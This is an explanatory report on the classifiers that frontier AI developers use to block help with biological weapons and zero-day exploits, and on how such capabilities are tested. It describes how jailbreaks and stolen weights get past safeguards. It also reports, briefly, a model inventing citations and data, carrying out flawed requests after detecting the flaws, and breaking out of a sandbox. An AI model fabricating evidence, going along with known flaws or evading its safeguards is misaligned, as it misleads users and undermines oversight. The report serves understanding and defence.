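# Classifiers that block biological-weapon and zero-day-exploit help in frontier AI models: what they detect, why they exist and where they fail

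## What the classifiers are and where they sit

A safety classifier is a small system that runs beside a large AI model and checks the model's input, its output or, in some designs, its internal activity. When the content falls into a restricted category, the classifier flags it, and the service withholds the answer or sends the request to a weaker model. On frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, developers use these classifiers in particular to block help with developing biological weapons and with finding and exploiting software flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

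A classifier needs people to define what is restricted, decide what happens after it flags something, and give a vaccine laboratory or a security firm a way to get the restriction lifted. The term "gate" covers this whole arrangement, including the classifier.

In software, the concern is the zero-day, a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, who have therefore had zero days to do so. A zero-day exploit is working code that uses such a flaw, for example to take control of a machine. The skills involved are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends, often with no visible difference in the request. A programmer who maintains a web browser and a criminal who wants to break into it can submit the same source code with the same question. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, classes requests to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous,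 since they may serve defence, and requests to build a chain of exploits as clearly dangerous. Biology has the same difficulty, because research on a disease and research on a weapon can share methods.

Developers focus on uplift, the extra ability a person gains from the model over what other available tools would give, so they do not try to withhold everything related to these subjects. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which accompanied the launch of Claude Opus 4, gives the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin as an example of information that the new protections do not aim to block. The formula is a single fact that anyone can look up. The experts Anthropic consulted were more concerned about long projects in which a person returns to the model repeatedly while working through a difficult, failure-prone process.

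### The path of a request

When a user types a question into a chat application, an input classifier reads it. In the design that Anthropic introduced with Opus 4, the classifiers are themselves language models, which the company fine-tuned on artificial examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. They run while the user waits, which limits how much computing they can use. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described the added computing as moderate.

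If the input check finds nothing, the question passes to the main model, which may itself decline to answer. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, and this response is called a trained refusal. Anthropic counted such training among the baseline protections of its models before Opus 4. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that those models also had classifiers of some kind, which the company improved in May 2025 to detect the long chains of specific questions that somebody building a biological weapon might ask.

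An output classifier then checks the model's answer. People who want forbidden help have good reason to disguise their requests, and a question that looks innocent can get past both the input check and the model's own refusal. The answer is harder to disguise because it usually has to contain the forbidden content to be useful.

What the user sees after a flag depends on the product, according to Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (the technical and safety report released with the models). In Anthropic's own web, desktop and mobile apps, the request automatically goes to a fallback model, the most recent Claude Opus, which is less capable, and a notice tells the user which model answered. Developers who use the programming interface get a fallback only if they set one up or opt in to it. Otherwise, the service blocks the request and returns a coded reason.

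Offline monitors review stored exchanges after the conversation is over. Because no user is waiting for them, they can be slower and more powerful than the real-time classifiers, but they cannot stop an answer that has already gone out. Anthropic says it uses them to estimate how often harmful exchanges got past the real-time checks, to find the methods people used, and to count the legitimate requests that the classifiers blocked by mistake. Later review can also lead to action against a user's account. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo that the company removes users who persistently try to get round its safeguards.

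This kind of review requires someone to store the conversations. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic monitors use of the November 2026 Claude models across multiple requests, and retains most customers' data for 30 days to make this possible. For businesses that do not want a supplier to hold their data at all, Anthropic is testing a version in which the automated monitoring runs on prompts and responses stored in the customer's own systems.

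### Errors, and the reason for several layers

A classifier can block a request that the rules permit, which is a false positive, or let through a request or answer that the rules restrict, which is a miss, or false negative. Making a given classifier more sensitive reduces misses but increases false positives, so a developer that worries more about misses will accept many false positives. Anthropic openly sets its classifiers to trigger on a range of requests that it believes are probably harmless. It calls this range a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

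Because of the safety margin, the term "false positive" can mean two things. In June 2026 Anthropic applied it to harmless requests that fall inside the margin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reserves it for uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". Under that definition, a harmless request inside the margin is not a false positive, because the company meant to block it. The distinction makes no difference to a penetration tester who cannot get an answer, but anyone comparing published false-positive rates needs to account for it.

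Classifiers can miss harmful content by accident or because someone deliberately evades them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one behaviour, but a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic built its 2025 protections mainly against universal jailbreaks, because a long weapons project would need many answers.

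No developer claims that any layer never fails, so they stack several, an approach that security engineers call defence in depth. In a hypothetical case where three checks each let through one harmful request in ten and their failures are independent, only one in a thousand gets past all three. In practice the failures are related, because a disguise that fools the input classifier is more likely than average to fool the main model too. The real gain is therefore smaller, and it is largest where the layers examine different material, such as the question, the answer and a month of account history. Mistaken blocks also accumulate. Three independent checks that each stop one harmless request in a hundred will together stop almost three in a hundred. Offline review adds no mistaken blocks as long as it only observes.

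### How a classifier differs from a refusal

A trained refusal and a classifier may look the same to the user, but the refusal is part of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, while the classifier is a separate program on the developer's servers. This separation has three practical consequences.

The developer can replace the classifier without retraining the model. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a prompting technique that bypassed Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique within weeks. The company says the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging work more often.

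A developer can also switch a classifier off for a single customer. Anthropic's 2025 arrangement, for example, exempted vetted organisations from certain classifier actions. A model's own refusals can vary by user too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a model trained so that it can refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. The model makes this adjustment itself, but something outside it still has to decide which users to flag.

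Because the classifier is separate from the model, it protects only the copies that the developer runs. Anyone who steals the weights gets the model without its classifiers. For this reason, Anthropic's 2025 protections paired the classifiers with measures against theft. The company thinks a highly sophisticated state attacker that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of stealing the weights of Mythos 5 and reaching its unguarded biological capabilities.

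A developer could instead try to keep the dangerous ability out of the model by removing hazardous material from the training data. A stolen copy would then be less dangerous, and a jailbreak would unlock less. But the model would also lack that knowledge when helping vaccine researchers, even those approved by a verification programme. The method also looks better suited to biology, where some of the hazard lies in particular documents, than to zero-days, where the dangerous skill is close to ordinary skill at reading and writing code.

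Anthropic tried a related approach when training the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It limited gains in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving language-model architectures. According to Help Net Security, the company says related abilities such as coding did not suffer. If outside testing confirms this, it would suggest that developers can sometimes hold back a narrow skill in training without much harm to other skills, though it would not show that they can do so for exploit writing.

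### Fable and Mythos: one model, two gates

Two products that Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026 show most clearly what a gate does. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. The two have the same weights. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Mythos as the same underlying model "with the safeguards lifted in some areas", so Mythos still has some safeguards.

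Fable 5 kept the narrow classifiers against chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic had put on all its recent frontier models. Anthropic also added much broader classifiers, which trigger on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system, and frontier AI development. In the company's applications, a request that triggered one went to Claude Opus 4.8. By Anthropic's count, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average is a poor guide to how often it happened to a virologist or a security engineer, whose sessions would be full of such requests. Complaints from users like these are a large part of the product's later history.

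Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 when the classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 when they do. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 is far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of exploit development, so a Glasswing partner has access to much stronger exploit-development capability than a member of the public who pays to use the same weights. These scores describe users who don't try to get around the classifiers.

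Policy sets the line between the two products, so Anthropic has been able to move it without waiting for a different model. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but kept blocking virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). With Fable 5.1, in September, it began letting all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which the June gate had blocked as ambiguous. In the 5.2 release of 9 November, Anthropic still offers one model under two names and opens Mythos to organisations that pass a verification programme in cybersecurity or the life sciences (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research, though Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1.

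Claude Enterprise customers outside the cyber verification programme have limited access to Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security notes that they can use it through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they have been fixed. Because the product is built for defence, these customers can use the model to find flaws but cannot direct it freely.

### First deployments

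Several entries below refer to risk tiers that the companies define for themselves. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. "High" and "Critical" come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Both policies are voluntary and call for stronger protections for models with more dangerous capabilities.

| Date | Developer | Step |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 launches under ASL-3, with real-time classifiers aimed at first only at biological weapons |
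| July 2025 | OpenAI | First launch that the company treats as "High" capability in biology |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | First launch that the company treats as "High" capability in cybersecurity |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Real-time cyber classifiers on Claude Opus 4.7 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 launches with broad cyber, biology and chemistry classifiers and fallback to Opus 4.8 |
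| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra launches as the company's first model at the "Critical" cyber level |

A tier is a judgement about risk, and a company can assign one without having measured the danger. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed it, because it could no longer rule the need out. OpenAI makes a more definite claim about Astra. It says that, given suitable tools and access, the model can discover zero-days in many well-defended systems and work out new methods of attack without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI also monitors Astra whenever the model uses tools in a public deployment, but it describes that system as a guard against misbehaviour by the model itself, which is different from catching a user who asks for an exploit.

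## Testing whether a model gives real help towards a biological weapon

When Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the possibility of AI helping individuals to build biological weapons was still "uncertain and not yet empirically established", according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). By June 2026, the company believed that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could give significant help to well-resourced attackers.

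Having volunteers try to build a real weapon with and without the model would settle whether it helps, but nobody can run that experiment. Testers instead use exam questions, expert interviews, written plans and harmless laboratory work. Each of these substitutes leaves out something that a real attempt would need.

### Who might get help, and with what

Someone with an undergraduate science degree and no laboratory experience would need guidance through nearly the whole project, from planning and acquiring materials to laboratory work and troubleshooting. In 2025, Anthropic expected such a person to ask the model dozens of questions over weeks or months, but it was not certain of this. A novice might instead quickly get a good plan from the model and carry it out alone, and the company provisionally left that case out of its main analysis.

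A trained biologist already has the routine skills and mostly lacks knowledge from outside their own field. A state programme can hire specialists and buy equipment, so a model would mainly help it work faster or replace expertise that very few people have. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. In a statement that the blog *chat gpt* (2025) reposted, OpenAI worried about both people with minimal expertise and highly skilled actors, and added that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remained a barrier, though not an absolute one.

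Much of the disagreement about novices concerns tacit knowledge, which is skill that is hard to put into words. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives as examples the subtle visual cues that show when a reaction is ready and the unwritten parts of a procedure. If people can only learn these things in a lab, a novice with a chatbot will still get stuck. The experts Anthropic surveyed generally agreed that tacit knowledge matters, but some thought its importance as a barrier might be overstated.

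In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) single out the physical part of tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing. They say another obstacle is that a suitable laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, though they note that many people already have access to one.

### Question sets

The cheapest test is a written exam. Ho and Berg looked at eight AI companies and found that automatically graded question sets, or benchmarks, made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had already overtaken human experts on most of the public benchmarks. Some benchmarks are also poor measures of the danger. In ProtocolQA, for example, the model has to spot errors deliberately inserted into a published laboratory procedure, but Ho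 and Berg point out that an attacker could look up the correct version.

They consider the Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT, much more informative. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, designed it to measure how well a model troubleshoots virology experiments, often with images. The answers are meant to be impossible to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. In the version Anthropic uses, a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct answer and no incorrect one. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 56%. But the test no longer helps much in deciding which models need protections, because even Claude Sonnet 3.7, which came out before Anthropic first applied ASL-3, beat the expert average.

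A low score on a test like this is good evidence that a model adds little risk. Ho and Berg argue that a high score is much harder to interpret, because benchmarks leave out so much of what happens in real work. The virologists averaged 22% even though they can do virology, so the score doesn't fully measure practical ability.

Anthropic also gives its models longer assignments that involve designing a complex process from end to end. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 and 0.77 on two such virology tasks, and Anthropic regards any score above 0.80 as notable. The older Opus 4.7 had scored 0.82 on the second task. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that omit small steps the marking scheme rewards, and doesn't think the newer model is less capable. That is plausible, but it means small differences in score on this test may reflect a model's writing style as much as its ability.

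Anthropic uses harmless design problems to test the rarer skill of designing something new. In one, the model studies measurements of RNA sequences, predicts how other sequences will behave and proposes better ones. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had given the same problem to 57 people with strong backgrounds in machine learning and biology. Mythos 5 beat the 90th-percentile human score on the prediction part. Anthropic considers this ability necessary but not sufficient for designing novel biological sequences. The test may understate what models can do. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the tests on Mythos 5's September successor, estimates that the humans had two to ten times the resources that Anthropic allowed the model.

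### Expert red teaming and written plans

In red teaming, specialists play the part of an attacker and judge the answers they get. Staff with biosecurity experience from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days questioning Opus 4, in its standard form and in a "helpful-only" version with the safeguards removed. They wrote a detailed report instead of giving a score. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, they found substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, but also critical errors in the model's answers that would have caused many attackers to fail.

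A year later, reviewers of Mythos 5 said it made expert research faster and broader. Several said it gave integrated design help that few people could provide on demand. They also caught it inventing citations and data, underestimating how failures accumulate in laboratory work, and carrying out flawed requests after identifying the flaws. Red teaming by experts can therefore overstate how much the same model would help a novice, who may miss mistakes that an expert would catch.

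A planning trial tests more directly how much a model helps a novice, and it adds a control group. For Opus 4, Anthropic recruited outside participants in groups of eight to ten and gave them up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

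The control group averaged 25%. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, or 1.70 times the control group's score, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times. Anthropic gives a margin of 11 to 13 points for each average. All participants made critical failures. The company had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but close enough that Anthropic would not rule out the need for ASL-3.

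Ho and Berg found these thresholds hard to interpret. Anthropic didn't explain where they came from, and it published neither the rubric nor the range of possible scores. With a control average of 25%, a fivefold uplift would require a score of 125%. If the scale stops at 100%, no model could have reached that multiple.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and credits only Anthropic with a human uplift trial, although Ho and Berg also mention a text-based one for Meta's Llama 3.

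Anthropic used more capable participants to test Mythos 5. Five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and someone skilled at using language models, worked on catastrophic biological scenarios. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least at acquisition and production. Every team's plan had critical gaps when stress-tested. Anthropic lists an internet-only comparison group for a parallel trial with ten chemists, but none for these five teams, so the biology result depends more on the participants' own impressions and the graders' judgement.

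A defensive exercise worried the company most. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three pairs included a plant pathology specialist and three included a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed all the specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

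Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 could substitute for rare expertise on at least some tasks. But with only six pairs, one unusually good microbiologist could have changed the result. Every pair had access to the model, so the comparison with unaided work relies on the graders' estimate. Nobody grew plants to test whether the plans would work.

### Laboratory trials

Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot in 2024 in which eight people carried out basic procedures. Some could use a version of Claude, and the others had only the internet. The company saw no sign that Claude improved people's performance, but both groups did surprisingly well. It concluded that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many had suggested, although it acknowledged that the experiment was small and the procedures were easy.

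A much larger test followed in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized controlled trial with 153 participants, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no procedures.

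The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet only and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

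Four people with the models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but no single task showed a statistically significant difference across all participants. The clearest sign of help was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without. Among those who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference.

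So few people finished that the researchers could learn little from the main comparison. They had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% in the two groups. With the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. They therefore added an analysis after the fact that pooled evidence from all the tasks and allowed for differences in individual skill. They estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have slightly lowered the success rate, had no effect or raised it considerably, but an increase to much more than 2.6 times is unlikely. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, participants with the models reached the step more often than the control group did.

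More than half of the control group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it requires sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye, skills that people normally learn from a mentor. Many more people failed at assembling DNA, where the models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Part of the difficulty of assembling DNA therefore came from the models' poor answers, and a better model could remove it.

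The main reason not to apply the trial's null result to the models of late 2026 is that it tested older models. The strongest were Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, which became available only in the trial's second half. Reviewers of Mythos 5 praised its specialist-grade design work, although they also found occasional errors that would be catastrophic if nobody checked them. Users may also have become better at working with models. In the trial, 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

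The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, which a person acting alone would have to obtain without attracting attention, and some of their tasks were simpler than the real ones. But a determined attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks. Every participant was a novice, so the trial has little bearing on how much a model could help an experienced team.

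### CB-1, CB-2 and "High"

Anthropic sets two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, known kinds of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons, so that a well-resourced team would not need to recruit one.

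OpenAI's "High" level in biology is close to CB-1. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches "High" when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI has since applied this level to cheaper, faster products. TokenFeed's *OpenAI's fastest model is now a biosecurity concern* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of OpenAI's quick-response models to receive it.

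| Level | Who gets the help | Kind of weapon | Determinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 (Anthropic) | People with basic technical training | Known | Anthropic treats Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as having it |
| CB-2 (Anthropic) | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Novel | Anthropic judges that none of these three models reaches it |
| "High" in biology (OpenAI) | Novices | Known | OpenAI has treated some launches as "High" since July 2025 |

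Anthropic applies the CB-1 label as much out of caution as on the basis of measurement. It finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether the label fits Mythos 5, and would need compelling evidence that it doesn't before treating the model as safe in this respect. It took the same position on Opus 5 in July 2026. For the less capable Sonnet 5, it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model gives limited uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability.

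Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be close to the CB-2 threshold and said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. The crop exercise and the red-teamers' reports were evidence that it had crossed the threshold. The main evidence against was that the model rarely came up with anything reviewers considered new, although it reliably recombined and extended published knowledge, and that it tended to go along with a user's plan even when it had detected a flaw. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially increase its chances of success, but could not replace most kinds of world-class expertise.

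ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to Anthropic's policy, reports that an earlier version of the threshold focused on assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Version 3.3 changed the test to whether a model can substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. Under a literal reading of the older wording, it would have been harder to conclude that a model that probably accelerates expert teams had not crossed the threshold.

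Anthropic gave Fable 5 its broad biology classifiers anyway, which limited the verdict's practical effect. *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*, from gentic.news, argues that this reveals a structural fault, because gaps in measurement make a "not crossed" verdict more likely in a system based on thresholds. It suggests adding intermediate warning levels.

### "Shown to help" and "cannot be ruled out"

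When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it explained that doubt alone was enough to require ASL-3 under its 2025 policy. Ho and Berg found no strong evidence in the existing tests that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still thought the ASL-3 decision was largely justified, because the tests indicated that the risk was plausible and could not rule it out.

Ho and Berg object that outsiders can check little of the testing. Anthropic withholds some thresholds and results that it considers too sensitive to publish, although it shares its complete assessment with its outside testing partners. Ho and Berg think some of this secrecy is justified, but not for details such as the range of a score. They also point out that companies have an incentive to test too little, because a worrying result brings restrictions on the product. They would put more trust in tests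 by government institutes or other third parties.

Anthropic addressed similar doubts that September without naming Epoch AI. It conceded that written plans are imperfect proxies for real attempts, but argued that they show a model could plausibly help a non-expert more than the internet does. On the physical work, it cited its pilot and a larger laboratory study that it was co-sponsoring through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which the Forum helped fund, appears to be that study. Its result supports the sceptics more than Anthropic's planning trial did, at least for the models of the time.

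The complaint about outside checking persists. The September review agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably does not reach CB-2, but notes that the judgement may depend on fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. Anthropic had given outside groups a near-final version of the model to assess other risks, such as autonomous behaviour, but the review found no sign that Anthropic had done the same for chemical and biological weapons.

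The public evidence therefore shows that models help novices write better plans and make modest progress in the laboratory, though newer models could have a larger effect. Many experts see a greater risk than this evidence shows. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. It also quotes Anthropic's view that five suspicious cases the company had disrupted were not evidence of imminent threats from attackers whom Claude was helping.

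Anthropic makes a stronger claim about expert teams. In August 2026 it wrote that its assessments show Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". The June tests support the narrower claim that the model saves experts a great deal of time and can sometimes make up for a missing specialist. It is unknown whether the model's designs would work, because Anthropic could not test them in a laboratory before launch.

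## Testing whether a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws

Testers can safely test a software attack, which they cannot do with a biological weapon. They let a model attack a copy of a real browser on an isolated machine and check whether it breaks in. This gives more direct evidence of what models can do with software flaws than is available for biological weapons. However, much of that evidence comes from the companies that sell the models, and most tests cover only part of an attack.

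### From a flaw to an attack

An attacker has to find an unknown flaw before exploiting it. Security teams have long searched for such flaws with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. A language model can also read the source code and reason about where it might fail.

The next step is to prove that the flaw is real, usually with an input that triggers it on demand, called a proof of concept. Language models sometimes report flaws that don't exist, and open-source maintainers waste time checking them. A proof of concept lets maintainers quickly confirm that a reported flaw is real.

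A crash alone may be of little use to an attacker. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept shows that someone can reach a bug, but not that they could do harm with it. A working exploit usually lets the attacker read and change memory that the program should protect, and then run their own code. Even then, modern software limits the damage. Browsers run the code from web pages in a sandbox, a closed-off area with few permissions. To take over the computer, the attacker has to chain exploits, using one to run code in the browser, another to leave the sandbox and perhaps a third to gain an administrator's rights.

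Using the chain on a live target takes more work. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes that finding the target, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection also take time and resources.

Defenders need the first two steps to repair anything, and they sometimes need the third. A maintainer with hundreds of bug reports needs to know which ones an attacker could use, and human judgement about this may no longer be reliable. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws that Xiao and colleagues studied. Claude Mythos Preview, the April 2026 predecessor of Mythos 5, produced a proof of concept for 13 of the 14 and used one of the "unlikely" flaws to take full control of the system. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, may need every step.

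A working exploit poses a more specific risk than a bug report. Turning a bug report into an attack still takes a skilled person or a capable model, while anyone who obtains a working exploit can use it. The risk is more specific still when someone asks for help attacking a named target that they don't own.

### Finding unknown flaws

In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of how well Claude Opus 4.6 finds flaws in open-source software. They put the model in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with the latest versions of the code and ordinary tools such as debuggers and fuzzers, but gave it no special instructions for using the tools.

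The researchers looked mainly for memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't touch, because standard tools detect such errors reliably. The model reviewed the crashes it had produced, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. Anthropic's security researchers then validated every flaw in the first round and wrote the patches by hand. As the number of flaws grew, the company brought in outside researchers to help.

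Anthropic reported more than 500 validated high-severity flaws, some of which had gone unnoticed for decades. One was in Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files. The model tried fuzzing and then reading the code, but neither worked. It then searched the project's change history, found an earlier security fix, and looked for other places that needed the same fix but lacked it.

Unknown flaws make a good test because the model cannot have memorised the answer. The human checks also make it credible that the flaws are real. But the study does not give the number or cost of the attempts, so the 500 flaws are weak evidence of how often a search succeeds. Anthropic had only begun to report them to maintainers, so outsiders could not yet check most of them. In a separate exercise, Anthropic sent 112 of Opus 4.6's findings to the makers of Firefox, and all proved real.

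In April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a similar method with the stronger model in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They gave it a short prompt asking for a vulnerability and let it work alone. They ran many copies in parallel, each on a different file to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, and began with the files the model had ranked as most promising. A final copy of the model discarded real but trivial bugs.

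Anthropic reports that the model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had been there for 27 years. Anthropic also claims the model found thousands of further flaws of high or critical severity. Human experts who reviewed 198 of the reports agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Anthropic extrapolated from this sample that the model had found more than a thousand critical flaws. The sample may not be typical of the rest, because the company sends its most severe findings to human reviewers first.

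Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic could not safely publish the details and instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports and exploits. These short codes reveal nothing about a document's contents, but they let anyone check later that Anthropic already had the document in April. They cannot confirm the total number or severity of the flaws.

### Building the exploits

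Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. When Anthropic asked it to write exploits for flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times and made partial progress another 29 times. The flaws were already known, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had fixed them all, so the experiment measured exploit writing separately from discovery.

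A broader test combined the two skills. Carlini and colleagues ran their models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded each run's worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, full control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. That is about one run in 700, a poor rate for a human expert, but it may be good enough for someone who can run thousands of copies of the model.

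Anthropic says it did not train the model specifically for this work. It attributes the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which it says also made the model better at patching. If so, exploit writing is hard to separate from ordinary programming skill.

Two academic benchmarks support the finding that Mythos Preview was far ahead of earlier models. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and many other programs. It splits exploit development into 16 abilities and checks each automatically. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview ran its own code in V8 through 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model in the same test setup did so with any of them. Anthropic tested its own models, and the benchmark's creators verified the results.

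On one V8 flaw, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Seunghyun Lee, one of those creators, had privately discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex. This is some evidence that the model can go beyond copying published exploits, at least when it starts from a known flaw.

The other benchmark, ExploitGym, covers 898 known flaws across many programs. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The testers allowed two hours per task and switched off some of the protections an attacker would normally face, so the scores are better evidence of the gap between the models than of the danger to a well-protected computer.

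### Attacking a whole network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours.

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in that network's ordinary computer systems, so the failure is weak evidence of its skill with industrial controls.

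AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could explain the rise from three to six on the first network, but the success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the first network in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI says that the early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, and that Glasswing participants received the much stronger April version. Results comparing the two companies' models can therefore differ depending on which version of Mythos Preview the testers had.

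### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

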